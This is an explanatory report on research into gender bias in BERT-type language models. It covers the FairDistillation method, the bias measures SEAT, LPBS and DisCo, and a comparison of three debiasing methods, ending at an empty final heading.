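# Pieter Delobelle's work on reducing gender bias in text classifiers and distilled language models

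## Gender bias in a language model and in the classifiers built on it

Gender bias in a language model is a link between gender and something that gender does not determine, such as an occupation or a character trait. The model learns the link from its training text. If "he" appears near "engineer" more often than "she" does, the model's predictions will reflect this, and so may the output of any program built on the model, such as one that sorts job applications. Researchers have tried to remove such links since at least 2016, at first from simple word representations and later from full language models. They were slower to check whether removing the links from a model also makes the programs built on it fairer.

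Pieter Delobelle, a computer scientist who works on fairness and Dutch language technology, co-wrote two studies of gender bias in language models and the classifiers built on them. He did his doctorate and a postdoc at KU Leuven in Belgium and has worked at Apple, and his 2025 Bluesky profile described him as an engineer at the German company Aleph Alpha. He has since moved, and *Audit Me If You Can*, by Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), which he co-wrote while at Aleph Alpha, lists him under KU Leuven and Pleias, a French developer of language models. In *Fair Distillation* (2022), Delobelle and Bettina Berendt, who works in Leuven and Berlin, asked whether gender stereotypes can be removed from a model with little computation by training a smaller model on the larger one's corrected predictions. In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), first author Ewoenam Tokpo of the University of Antwerp,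 Delobelle, Berendt and Toon Calders, also of Antwerp, asked how much such corrections help once the model is turned into a text classifier. Both studies treat gender as binary, a limitation both papers acknowledge.

### Filling in a blank, then learning a task

The studies use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and close relatives of it. BERT learns by masked word prediction: the training software hides a word in a sentence, and the model has to predict it from the words that remain. Given "___ is a doctor", the model returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, which in the standard lower-case English version means 30,522 numbers. Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to raise

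log P(hidden word | rest of the sentence)

over a very large body of text. Nothing in this objective separates grammar from stereotype. Both help the model to predict the missing word, so it learns both. For the doctor sentence, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, a survey of bias measures, report that BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615.

This first stage is called pretraining, and the pretrained model it produces can do little besides fill in blanks. To make it useful, a developer adds a small layer on top and continues training on labelled examples of one task, a second stage called fine-tuning. One task that recurs throughout this literature uses Bias-in-Bios, a collection of biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's profession. The classifier has to predict the profession from the biography.

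Bias can enter during pretraining or fine-tuning. The pretraining text may link "nurse" with "she". If most of the surgeons in the labelled biographies are men, a classifier can also learn to use "he" as a clue to "surgeon", even if the pretrained model does not link the two. When the classifier then overlooks female surgeons, the error alone is not enough to identify its source. According to Delobelle and Berendt, the source may be the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model or a combination.

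### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

Researchers call the stereotyped associations inside the pretrained model intrinsic bias, which they can measure without any task. Extrinsic bias is unequal behaviour towards groups in a system built on the model for a task. Measuring it requires that task. For example, researchers might compare how often a classifier recognises female and male surgeons as surgeons.

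Papers differ slightly in what they mean by "extrinsic" bias. In their survey, Delobelle and colleagues use the term for the bias that the labelled data add during fine-tuning. Tokpo and colleagues use it for any bias in the finished classifier, whichever stage it came from. The rest of this report uses the broader sense. If extrinsic bias came only from the fine-tuning data by definition, no repair to the pretrained model could reduce it, and the 2023 study would have nothing to test.

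Each kind of bias is associated with a different kind of harm. A pretrained model that encodes a stereotype causes representational harm by portraying a group in a demeaning or narrowing way. The 2026 University of Amsterdam thesis *Taking a step back Measuring and mitigating bias in language models* gives the example of a model that depicts scientists as male, and so normalises the association over millions of interactions. Allocative harm arises only when someone uses a model to make decisions and the resulting system gives or withholds a resource, such as a job or a loan, unequally.

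Hiring is the usual example, and the problem persists in models newer than BERT. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found large language models biased by gender, disability and educational background when screening CVs and biographies. They also had GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, score about 50,000 biographies from Bias-in-Bios by profession. Its results were measured on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones. They differed between two demographic groups by roughly 0.02 to 0.045, which is small, but a screening system applies that gap to every applicant.

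### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), the best-known way of reducing intrinsic bias, changes the pretraining text. Wherever a sentence contains a word that states gender, such as "she" or "father", software adds a copy of the sentence with that word swapped for its counterpart. For example, it keeps "He is a doctor" and adds "She is a doctor". Both words then appear equally often before "is a doctor", so these sentences don't train the model to predict one over the other.

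Swapping the words takes little computation, but CDA also enlarges the training text and, more seriously, requires pretraining the model again, which discards the work that went into the original. When Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied CDA to the large version of BERT in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, pretraining took a million steps and 36 hours on a bank of Google's specialised chips. A well-equipped company can do that once, but a university group may be unable to repeat it for Dutch or for another kind of bias. One variant replaces sentences instead of adding copies, so the training text stays the same size, but the model still has to be retrained.

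Webster and colleagues at Google did try a shorter procedure, in which they trained the public model further on swapped sentences only. This changed the bias scores more than the full procedure did, but it tended to overshoot, and in some runs professions became associated with the opposite gender from the one in the original data. Tokpo and colleagues avoided the expense of pretraining by using the CDA models that the Google team had already trained. FairDistillation, the method of the 2022 study, is meant to achieve the effect of CDA without pretraining from scratch.

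### Three measures of intrinsic bias

The two studies use three measures of intrinsic bias to check whether a method has reduced it. All three relate gender words to stereotype words, such as "nurse" or "engineer", which people associate with a gender although the words do not state one.

**SEAT**, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, comes from May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. It relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words or sentences. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles. In the arrangement that Tokpo and colleagues use, each stereotype word x first gets a score of its own:

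s(x) = average of cos(x, a) over female gender words a − average of cos(x, b) over male gender words b

The test then compares the two groups of stereotype words:

SEAT = sum of s(x) over female stereotype words − sum of s(x) over male stereotype words

In an invented example, "nurse" has an average cosine of 0.50 with the female gender words and 0.40 with the male ones, while "engineer" has 0.35 and 0.45. Then s is 0.10 for "nurse" and −0.10 for "engineer", and SEAT for this pair is 0.20. A model without the stereotype would score about zero. May and colleagues also compute an effect size to compare tests of different sizes. It is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the words.

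The original version of SEAT puts each word into a bland sentence such as "This is ___." and uses the embedding of the whole sentence, whereas Tokpo and colleagues use the embedding of the word. On BERT, May and colleagues found a highly significant association of men with mathematics and women with the arts (p = 0.00001), but no significant association in a nearly identical test with science in place of mathematics (p = 0.14). They warned that SEAT can detect bias but cannot establish its absence. This makes it awkward to use for confirming that debiasing has worked, since the hoped-for result is a score near zero.

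**LPBS**, the log probability bias score, dispenses with cosines and uses the model's own predictions. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, developed it after a cosine test had found no significant bias in BERT. The raw probability of 0.615 for "He" in the doctor sentence will not do as a measure, because "he" is a likely opening for almost any sentence of that form. So one asks the model twice. The first query hides only the gender word ("___ is an engineer") and yields P(he | engineer). The second hides the profession as well ("___ is a ___") and yields P(he), the prior probability. The association is the logarithm of their ratio, and the bias score is the difference between the associations for the two gender words:

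LPBS = log( P(he | engineer) / P(he) ) − log( P(she | engineer) / P(she) )

Here is an example with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in "___ is an engineer" | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Prior probability in "___ is a ___" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.41 | −0.69 |

The score is 0.41 − (−0.69) = 1.10. The model gives "he" six times the probability of "she" before "is an engineer", but it already gives "he" twice the probability when no profession is given. The profession therefore increases the ratio by a factor of three, and the logarithm of three is 1.10. LPBS doesn't measure a general preference for "he", so a method that halves this preference in every sentence, with or without a profession, doesn't change the score.

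Kurita and colleagues applied the score to job titles from the thousand best-paid records in a list of public employees in Maryland, and BERT associated 88.5% of them more strongly with "he". They saw this as a reason for concern about using BERT to filter résumés. In the same experiment, however, BERT also associated 80.0% of a list of positive character traits and 78.9% of a list of negative ones more strongly with "he", so much of the bias apparently has little to do with prestige or pay.

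The two Delobelle studies compute LPBS differently. Delobelle and Berendt keep the sign, so a positive score means a stereotypical association and a negative score means the reverse. Tokpo and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair of gender words and each stereotype word, then add up the results. Their score is never negative, and it is the same for a model that associates engineers with women as for one that associates them equally strongly with men. Scores from the two papers therefore cannot be compared.

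**DisCo**, short for "discovery of correlations", turns the question round: it supplies the gender and looks at what the model predicts next. Webster and colleagues wrote templates such as "___ studied ___ at college", filled the first blank with a name or a gendered noun, and recorded the model's three most probable words for the second. A statistical test then picks out the words that the model supplies significantly more often for one gender:

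DisCo = number of words with a significant gender difference, averaged over the templates

The large BERT model scored 3.4 with first names and 1.0 with gendered nouns. "Art" and "music" were among the subjects of study that differed by gender. When the researchers assigned the names and nouns to two random groups, the score fell to 0.1 or less, so chance does not explain the result. DisCo has the advantage of not needing a list of stereotypes in advance, but it still depends on the words that go into the first blank. CDA with a list of gendered nouns that contained no names lowered the score for nouns from 1.0 to 0.1, but the score for names only from 3.4 to 3.1.

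Delobelle and Berendt found no significant words when they ran the original DisCo on their models. They replaced the count of significant words with the difference in the probabilities of the predicted words, which can be negative, so their DisCo scores are not comparable with Google's either.

### The assumption behind the repairs

The harm to a job applicant happens in the classifier, but researchers work on the pretrained model because thousands of classifiers may be built on it. If a less biased model yields fairer classifiers, one fix improves them all. Webster and colleagues recommended this approach: "mitigate once and have improvements carry through to any number of downstream tasks." Delobelle and Berendt left extrinsic bias out of their study, but they considered work on intrinsic bias crucial, partly because people build on these models. Tokpo and colleagues test the assumption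 that a less biased model yields fairer classifiers, which they call intuitive.

There was some evidence that gender bias in a language model carries over to classifiers built on it. Kurita and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's embeddings to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, or whether it refers to neither. The training set had a thousand male and a thousand female pronouns, and "neither" was the right answer for 103 of the male pronouns and 98 of the female ones. The classifier still gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones. Because the training data were balanced, the researchers attributed the difference to BERT.

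The Google results are more mixed than the recommendation suggests. After CDA, the large BERT model relied less on gender stereotypes when resolving pronouns and judging sentence similarity. In the similarity task, the correlation between its judgements and the real share of women in each profession dropped from 0.56 to 0.06. Both tests use artificial sentences and the same list of gender words as CDA. On Bias-in-Bios, the only one of the three tasks with real text from the web, measured bias rose from 0.29 to 0.32, a change within the margin of error. Webster and colleagues cautioned that the dataset contains faulty labels. They also suggested that knowledge of gender may help on this task. A model with no concept of gender would score zero on the other two tests by definition, but Bias-in-Bios requires a classifier to do equally well on biographies of women and of men. People may write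 those biographies differently, and a model that encodes the difference could be better able to treat both groups alike than one that has lost it.

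## FairDistillation: training a smaller model on corrected predictions

Delobelle and Berendt built FairDistillation on knowledge distillation, a standard technique for reducing the compute needed to run a model. They added a rule that corrects the larger model's predictions before the smaller one learns from them.

### How distillation works

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which word was hidden. If the hidden word in "___ is a doctor" was "She", then "He" counts as just as wrong as "banana". In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the probability that an existing model (the teacher) gives to every word in the vocabulary. These probabilities show that pronouns and names fit the blank and that most verbs do not, so the student needs less training, but they also contain the teacher's stereotypes.

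Both models first compute a raw score z for each word. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(word i) = exp(z_i / T) / sum of exp(z_j / T) over all words j

T is the temperature, which controls how much the less likely words count. Suppose three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 2 they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the student learns more about the second and third choices.

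The best-known distilled version of BERT is DistilBERT. Its developers trained it to minimise a weighted sum of three losses, or measures of error:

L = α_ce · L_ce + α_mlm · L_mlm + α_cos · L_cos

L_ce is large when the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. L_mlm is the word-prediction loss used in pretraining. L_cos compares the two models' internal embeddings. Delobelle and Berendt follow DistilBERT's procedure, although they mention only the first two losses when describing a training step.

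### The equality rule

A training step in FairDistillation has five parts:

1. The teacher and the student receive the same sentence and predict the hidden word.
2. The teacher's probabilities go to a rule engine.
3. The rule engine changes the probabilities of certain words, such as "he" and "she".
4. The software computes L_ce from the corrected teacher probabilities and the student's own.
5. It computes L_mlm from the student's probabilities and the actual word.

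The rule requires "he" and "she" to be equally probable, so the software replaces both values with their mean. If the teacher assigns "he" a probability of 0.50 and "she" 0.10, both become 0.30. Their total stays at 0.60, and no other word's probability changes. Delobelle and Berendt also tried more elaborate rules in a logic programming language, but these often took more than half a second per training example.

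The rule averages probabilities regardless of context. In "My sister said that ___ was tired", a teacher might give "she" 0.90 and "he" 0.02, and the rule would turn both into 0.46. CDA avoids this if it swaps every gender word in the sentence, because "my brother" then appears with "he". In FairDistillation, the student has to learn that a sister is "she" from the ordinary word-prediction loss. Delobelle and Berendt left this loss uncorrected because they considered the context a useful signal, but they acknowledged that the student could learn stereotypes from it too.

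They also gave the student six layers, as in DistilBERT, instead of the teacher's twelve, and initialized its weights randomly. Copying some of the teacher's weights would have given the student a head start, but might also have copied the associations that the rule is meant to remove.

Training the English student took three passes of 70 hours each on four Nvidia V100 processors. The Dutch one took three passes of about 40 hours on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Plain distillation took just as long, so the rule adds almost no training time. Delobelle and Berendt say their method needs considerably fewer computing resources than the alternatives. This is plausible, since the Dutch student needed only 2.5% of the teacher's training text. However, they did not run CDA for comparison, so they have no figures for how much bias it would have removed or how much computation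 it would have needed.

### English results

For English, the teacher was the standard lower-case BERT. In the table, IMDB tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive or negative, and CoLA tests whether it can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Higher scores are better on both.

| | BERT | DistilBERT | FairDistillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPBS | 1.16 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| DisCo | −0.48 | −0.55 | 0.25 |
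| IMDB | 93.5 | 92.8 | 85.5 |
| CoLA | 52.1 | 51.3 | 38.5 |

Delobelle and Berendt write that the associations decreased on all three measures, but their English table has only two. LPBS improved from a clear stereotype to a slight association in the opposite direction. Most of that change also appears in DistilBERT, which had no equality rule, and FairDistillation's score is only 0.11 closer to zero than DistilBERT's.

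FairDistillation's DisCo score is the best of the three if judged by distance from zero, which makes more sense for a difference that can be positive or negative. According to the table's caption, however, lower values are better, and by that standard FairDistillation has the worst score.

The student also lost accuracy. It scored below DistilBERT on IMDB and on all eight tests used from GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes CoLA. The paper gives the loss on IMDB as 10%, though its table shows eight percentage points, and notes that the student was fine-tuned on fewer reviews because some were set aside for validation. The paper attributes most of the overall loss to distillation. The results for IMDB and CoLA do not support this, since DistilBERT lost less than one point against BERT on each. But the equality rule is not necessarily the cause either, because DistilBERT also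 differed from the student in its training text and starting weights.

Comparisons with BERT are less reliable on GLUE, because BERT's scores come from the test set and both students' scores come from the development set. On one task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT scores 71.2 and DistilBERT 88.5, but a student model is unlikely to outperform its teacher by 17 points.

### Dutch and French results

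The Dutch teacher was RobBERT, which Delobelle and Berendt had developed with Thomas Winters. The three had already made smaller versions by plain distillation, as described in *RobBERTje* (Delobelle, Winters and Berendt, 2022). One of these was compared with the FairDistillation student. Both models have 74 million parameters, and each was trained on one gigabyte of web text.

| | RobBERT | RobBERTje | FairDistillation |
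|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ranking difference | −7.47 | −6.66 | −3.98 |
| LPBS | 1.13 | −0.45 | 1.14 |
| DisCo | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.08 |

This is a better test of the rule than the English one, and the rule lowered accuracy only slightly. The two students differ by at most one point on four language tasks. Delobelle and Berendt state that both keep at least 97.5% of the teacher's performance, which holds for three of the tasks. On the fourth, recognising names of people, places and organisations, both scored 82.7, about 93% of RobBERT's 89.1.

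The mean ranking difference is the clearest evidence for the method. The researchers took the Dutch equivalent of "___ is a [profession]", ranked all words by their probability in the blank, and compared the positions of "hij" (he) and "zij" (she). On average, RobBERT ranked "hij" about seven and a half positions ahead of "zij", and the FairDistillation student ranked it about four ahead. Plain distillation accounts for less than one position of the improvement. RobBERT ranked "zij" first for one profession, and the FairDistillation student did so for 15.

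FairDistillation did not improve LPBS, while plain distillation brought it below zero. Delobelle and Berendt explain that their method corrects the model's general preference for one pronoun, which LPBS does not measure. The context can still affect individual predictions through the word-prediction loss. They add that some Dutch job titles are gendered, so a link between title and pronoun is not always undesirable.

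That explanation is incomplete. The rule makes the two pronouns equally likely both when the profession is visible and when it is hidden, so a student that copied the corrected teacher perfectly would have an LPBS of zero and a ranking difference close to zero. The remaining bias must have another source, most likely the uncorrected word-prediction loss. It is still unclear why the Dutch student kept its teacher's LPBS, because RobBERTje was also trained with that loss and its LPBS fell. LPBS also fell in English, under the same kind of rule.

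None of the bias scores has a margin of error, but the RobBERTje models give some idea of how much LPBS varies. Three of them have the same architecture and differ only in how the developers ordered or joined the training sentences, yet they scored −0.50, −0.52 and −0.67. That range of 0.17 is wider than the 0.11 gap between DistilBERT and FairDistillation in English, so the English gain over plain distillation could be chance, though the Dutch gap in LPBS is far too large for that.

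Delobelle and Berendt also tried FairDistillation on the French model CamemBERT. LPBS went from 1.99 to −0.85 and DisCo from −1.15 to 0.04, while accuracy on a test of logical inference dropped from 82.5 to 75.6. They treat this experiment as exploratory because neither is a native French speaker. French speakers told them, for instance, that the feminine form of a job title can also mean the wife of a man with that job.

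In a more recent bachelor's thesis at Leiden, *Mitigating gender bias in a Dutch language model*, Faber (2026) tried a different way to reduce bias with little compute. She continued the pretraining of another Dutch model, BERTje, on 1.26 million words from the feminist magazine *LOVER*, then tested it on 500 occupations using profession templates like the one above. For each occupation, she divided the probability of the more likely gender by that of the other. The mean of this ratio fell by up to 97.5%, depending on the template. A few extreme ratios inflate such a mean, so the ratio for a typical occupation may have changed much less. Accuracy on two standard language tasks held steady.

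### What the method cannot do

The equality rule only handles words that are single vocabulary entries, such as "he" and "she". BERT-type models split rarer words, including many names, into pieces. Delobelle and Berendt note that this especially affects work on bias against minority groups, where names matter and are often missing from the vocabulary. The rule can equalise more than two words, so it could in principle include non-binary pronouns, but the same problem arises if a pronoun consists of several pieces. The published experiments cover only "he" and "she" and their Dutch and French counterparts.

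Delobelle and Berendt did not study extrinsic bias, so they fine-tuned the students only to measure their accuracy. A developer could still advertise a classifier as fair because its underlying model had gone through FairDistillation. They warn against using their method as such a "rubber stamp" and urge developers to examine both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model in the setting where people will use them.

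### Whether distillation by itself reduces bias

Plain distillation lowered LPBS in both languages, so it is unclear whether the rule is needed. In the RobBERTje study, the teacher scored 1.10 and the four students scored between −0.67 and 0.04. Delobelle, Winters and Berendt suggest that learning from a teacher's probabilities acts as regularisation, which keeps the student from fitting its training text too closely. The student would then learn grammar but only some of the stereotypes. They did not test this explanation separately.

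A less welcome possibility is that the student has learned less about gender. *DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) introduced a test to distinguish the two possibilities. It has 1,522 sentences that don't indicate the gender of the hidden word and 984 that do. For each sentence, the test measures the gap in probability between the most probable male word and the most probable female word. A good model has a small gap in the first group and a large one in the second. The two scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

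| | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality where gender is open | 63.9 | 93.6 |
| Distinction where gender is clear | 58.0 | 30.1 |

DistilBERT looks much fairer than BERT on the first score, but it also distinguishes far less between the genders when the sentence makes the answer clear. In those sentences, BERT's top prediction was a gender word, male or female, 80% of the time, compared with 58% for DistilBERT. Zakizadeh and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT has become worse at filling blanks in general. If it gives all gender words low probabilities, the gap between them shrinks too. For example, suppose two models both rate "he" five times as likely as "she". If one gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, its gap is 0.40, and if the other gives them 0.10 and 0.02, its gap is only 0.08.

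This cannot fully explain the drop in LPBS, which uses ratios and would not change if all gender words became less likely by the same factor. Still, a student that has never learned which pronoun goes with which profession will score well on LPBS for the wrong reason. Zakizadeh and colleagues did not test FairDistillation, but this kind of loss is a particular risk there because its rule equalises the pronouns even after "my sister". Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, proposes that developers publish what a student has lost alongside the scores it has kept, which would include any lost knowledge of gender.

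Other researchers found that distillation increases bias or makes little difference to it. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, report that DistilBERT is more biased than BERT. They reduced the increase with a variant of mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of examples. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, fine-tuned both models to predict occupations from biographies. The two classifiers were about equally fair for most occupations, and DistilBERT's was as fair or fairer for the occupations with the most uneven gender balance. The gender balance of the fine-tuning data mattered more. The average gap between women and men was 0.42 with the original balance and 0.13 when each occupation had equal numbers of both. Leteno and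 colleagues cite FairDistillation as evidence that distillation can worsen bias, but Delobelle and Berendt report the reverse.

The most informative comparison comes from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that writes text by predicting the next word. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) had the models continue roughly 10,000 sentence openings about professions, then counted how many continuations were recognisably about men and how many about women. Their score divides the smaller count by the larger, so 1 means the counts are equal. The teacher scored 0.56 and a student distilled without any bias correction scored 0.49, so distillation made the imbalance slightly worse here.

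Gupta and colleagues then ran the teacher on both a sentence such as "She works as a" and its gender-swapped version, "He works as a", and trained the student on the combined predictions. They also added the swapped sentences to the training text, as in CDA. Combining the predictions alone raised the student's score to at most 0.59, and adding the swapped sentences alone raised it to 0.75. The best version with both changes reached 0.90, with little loss in the quality of the student's predictions.

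FairDistillation corrects the teacher's predictions but does not change the text. In this experiment, correcting the predictions was the less effective of the two changes. The methods differ, but the result fits the suspicion that the uncorrected word-prediction loss reintroduced stereotypes. Gupta and colleagues also dropped L_cos because they saw no easy way to correct the teacher's embeddings. But their success did not extend to classification. When they trained occupation classifiers on the models, the gap between women and men in the share of correctly recognised cases stayed at about 0.10 for the teacher and all the students.

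### Starting from the teacher's weights

More recent work appears to contradict one of FairDistillation's design choices. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) found that students of debiased teachers were often not as robust as the teachers themselves. These biases were mostly shortcuts in the data, such as judging that two sentences agree because they share many words. Gender played a part only in one set of photographs, where a model can use it to guess whether someone has blond hair.

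Cheng and colleagues recommend three remedies, of which starting the student from the teacher's weights helped least. They measured how much a model's accuracy drops on examples where the shortcut is misleading, and compared the student's drop with the teacher's. The average difference was 12.7 points with ordinary distillation and 11.5 with the teacher's weights, an improvement they describe as non-significant. Better training data reduced the difference to 8.2, and distilling in several stages, each to a slightly smaller model, reduced it to 9.9.

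The advice and FairDistillation apply to different kinds of teacher, so they conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues want to preserve what a debiased teacher has learned, so copying its weights makes sense. Delobelle and Berendt start from a biased teacher and correct only its predictions, so a student with copied weights could inherit the bias despite the correction. They did not train a second student with copied weights, so we don't know how much the random start helped or how much it lowered accuracy.

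A developer can also try to repair a student after distillation. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, did this for small GPT-2 and Qwen models without the data used to distil them. The models' scores for truthfulness and everyday ethics improved by 1.6% to 8.6%, with little change in how well they predict text. The researchers did not measure gender bias.

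## What three debiasing methods leave in the embeddings

FairDistillation produces a new, smaller model. Tokpo and colleagues instead examined three ways of debiasing a model at its original size, using the large versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a BERT variant whose layers share parameters. CDA adds gender-swapped sentences to the pretraining text. Context-debias retrains the finished model. Sent-debias leaves the model unchanged and edits its output embeddings.

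### Context-debias

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) introduced Context-debias in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*. To avoid pretraining new models, they retrained existing ones on about 88,000 sentences of news commentary, using a single consumer graphics card.

The retraining makes the embeddings of stereotype words orthogonal (at right angles) to those of gender words, so that their inner product is zero. BERT gives a word a different embedding in every sentence, so the method first averages the embeddings of each gender word a over all the sentences that contain it. If v(a) is this average and E(t, x) is the embedding of stereotype word t in sentence x, the loss is

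L_orth = sum of (v(a) · E(t, x))² over all a, t and x

A model could bring this to zero by ruining its embeddings, for example by setting them all to zero. A second loss therefore penalises any drift from the original model, summed over every word w in the sentences that contain gender words:

L_keep = sum of ‖E(w, x) − E_original(w, x)‖² over all w and x

The total loss is L = 0.2 · L_orth + 0.8 · L_keep, with weights that Kaneko and Bollegala found by trial. Applying both losses in every layer worked best.

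Orthogonality is a stricter condition than neutrality. "Nurse" would be neutral if it were equally similar to "woman" and "man", but L_orth pushes both similarities towards zero, which also weakens anything else the words have in common, such as referring to people. BERT's average score on five language tasks fell only slightly, from 75.8 to 74.9, but the score of RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more text, fell from 80.6 to 68.7. RoBERTa's score fell further, to 66.5, when Kaneko and Bollegala picked the words for the two lists at random, so the damage probably comes more from the retraining itself than from the loss of gender information.

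### Sent-debias

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, took sentences with gender words from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit and transcripts of speech, and made a copy of each with the gender swapped. The two versions of a sentence should differ only in gender. A standard technique called principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most, then supplies one or more directions v_1, …, v_k, each of length 1. Together these form the gender subspace. The method subtracts from each embedding h its projection onto that subspace:

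h_debiased = h − sum of (h · v_j) v_j over j = 1, …, k

In two dimensions, suppose the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a sentence has the embedding (2, 1). Their inner product is 2, so the projection onto the gender direction is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose inner product with the gender direction is zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the subspace to be removed is usually one-dimensional, according to *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for such methods.

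Tokpo and colleagues describe a further step that places paired words such as "man" and "woman" at equal distances from neutral ones. Liang and colleagues omitted it because nobody could find all the sentence pairs it would require. They also could not reliably identify neutral sentences, so they subtracted the projection from every sentence, including ones like "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning. Researchers still use Sent-debias on newer models. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) applies it to the last layer of Aya-expanse-8B, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model.

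### Conflicting scores from SEAT and LPBS

Tokpo and colleagues measured each version of BERT-large with SEAT, which compares embeddings, and with LPBS, which compares the probabilities of gender words. The last column shows scores on a variant of LPBS in which the model predicts the stereotype word. Lower scores are better in every column.

| BERT-large | SEAT effect size | LPBS | LPBS, predicting stereotype words |
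|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.886 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 1.180 |
| Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.322 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.351 |

Context-debias removes most of the bias measured by SEAT but increases the bias measured by LPBS. Sent-debias removes none of the bias on SEAT but more than half of it on LPBS. Only CDA reduces bias on both measures, by about a third on SEAT and two thirds on LPBS. According to the study's text, Sent-debias makes the SEAT result worse, but the table shows no change.

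Context-debias's good SEAT score is expected, because SEAT adds up cosines between stereotype words and gender words, and L_orth trains the model to make nearly the same quantities zero. Kaneko and Bollegala also used one of the SEAT tests to choose their training settings. Neither of their losses involves word prediction, so the retraining does not directly control the probabilities that LPBS uses.

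It is harder to explain why Sent-debias left the SEAT results unchanged. Weakening every association by the same factor would not explain it. The effect size would stay the same, because the standard deviation in its denominator would shrink too, but the undivided SEAT score would fall, and it is 0.055 both before and after. On ALBERT-large, the effect size went from 1.715 to 1.717. The study gives no explanation, but perhaps SEAT was run on word embeddings that the subtraction had barely changed.

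LPBS may overstate how much bias Sent-debias removes, because the method changes only the final embedding, from which the model predicts the hidden gender word. Removing the gender direction from that embedding brings the probabilities of the two pronouns closer together for any profession, even if the embedding of "engineer" still has a male association. Tokpo and colleagues write that the method ends up "debiasing the attribute terms rather than the stereotype terms", where "attribute terms" are gender words.

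They therefore tried the variant in the last column, which supplies the gender word and hides the stereotype word, though it works only for stereotype words that are single vocabulary entries. Sent-debias still had the lowest score, so the objection to LPBS is sound but does not explain the whole improvement. On ALBERT-large, Sent-debias was again the best on both versions, but the two versions gave opposite results for the other methods. Context-debias raised LPBS from 0.870 to 1.343 and lowered the variant from 0.446 to 0.346, while CDA lowered LPBS to 0.654 and raised the variant to 0.772.

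The same four researchers had already found such conflicts in their 2022 survey, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. They drew random sets of ten professions and found that different versions of SEAT often ranked the sets in different orders of bias. Scores based on "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" were slightly negatively correlated, even though the two templates use the same words. Results were more stable with the embedding of the word itself than with that of the whole sentence, which is why the 2023 study uses word embeddings for SEAT. The researchers recommended combining measures that do not use embeddings directly, such as LPBS or DisCo, with a word-level embedding measure, and also testing the finished system on a real task.

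### A probe for gender information

Since the existing measures conflicted, Tokpo and colleagues built a probe, a simple classifier that predicts "female" or "male" from an embedding. They trained it on the embeddings of gender words such as "she" and "father", and tested it on gender words it had not seen. Then they applied it to stereotype words such as "nurse" and "engineer", taken from sentences without any gender words. If the embeddings of these words contain no trace of gender, the probe can do no better than chance.

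The two figures reported for the stereotype words are accuracy and confidence. Accuracy is the share of guesses that match the stereotype. Confidence is the average distance between the probe's probability and 0.5, so it runs from 0 (undecided) to 0.5 (certain).

| | BERT-large accuracy | BERT-large confidence | ALBERT-large accuracy | ALBERT-large confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
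| Context-debias | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Sent-debias | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| CDA | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

Sent-debias reduces the probe's confidence almost to zero but hardly affects its accuracy. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a probability falls. For example, if the probe gives every female stereotype word a 0.52 probability of being female and every male one a 0.48 probability, it has 100% accuracy with a confidence of 0.02.

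Such a faint signal can still matter because a classifier can amplify it. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and converts it to a probability. A probability of 0.52 corresponds to a sum of 0.08. If further training made all the weights 25 times as large, the sum would be 2 and the probability 0.88.

### Hidden or removed

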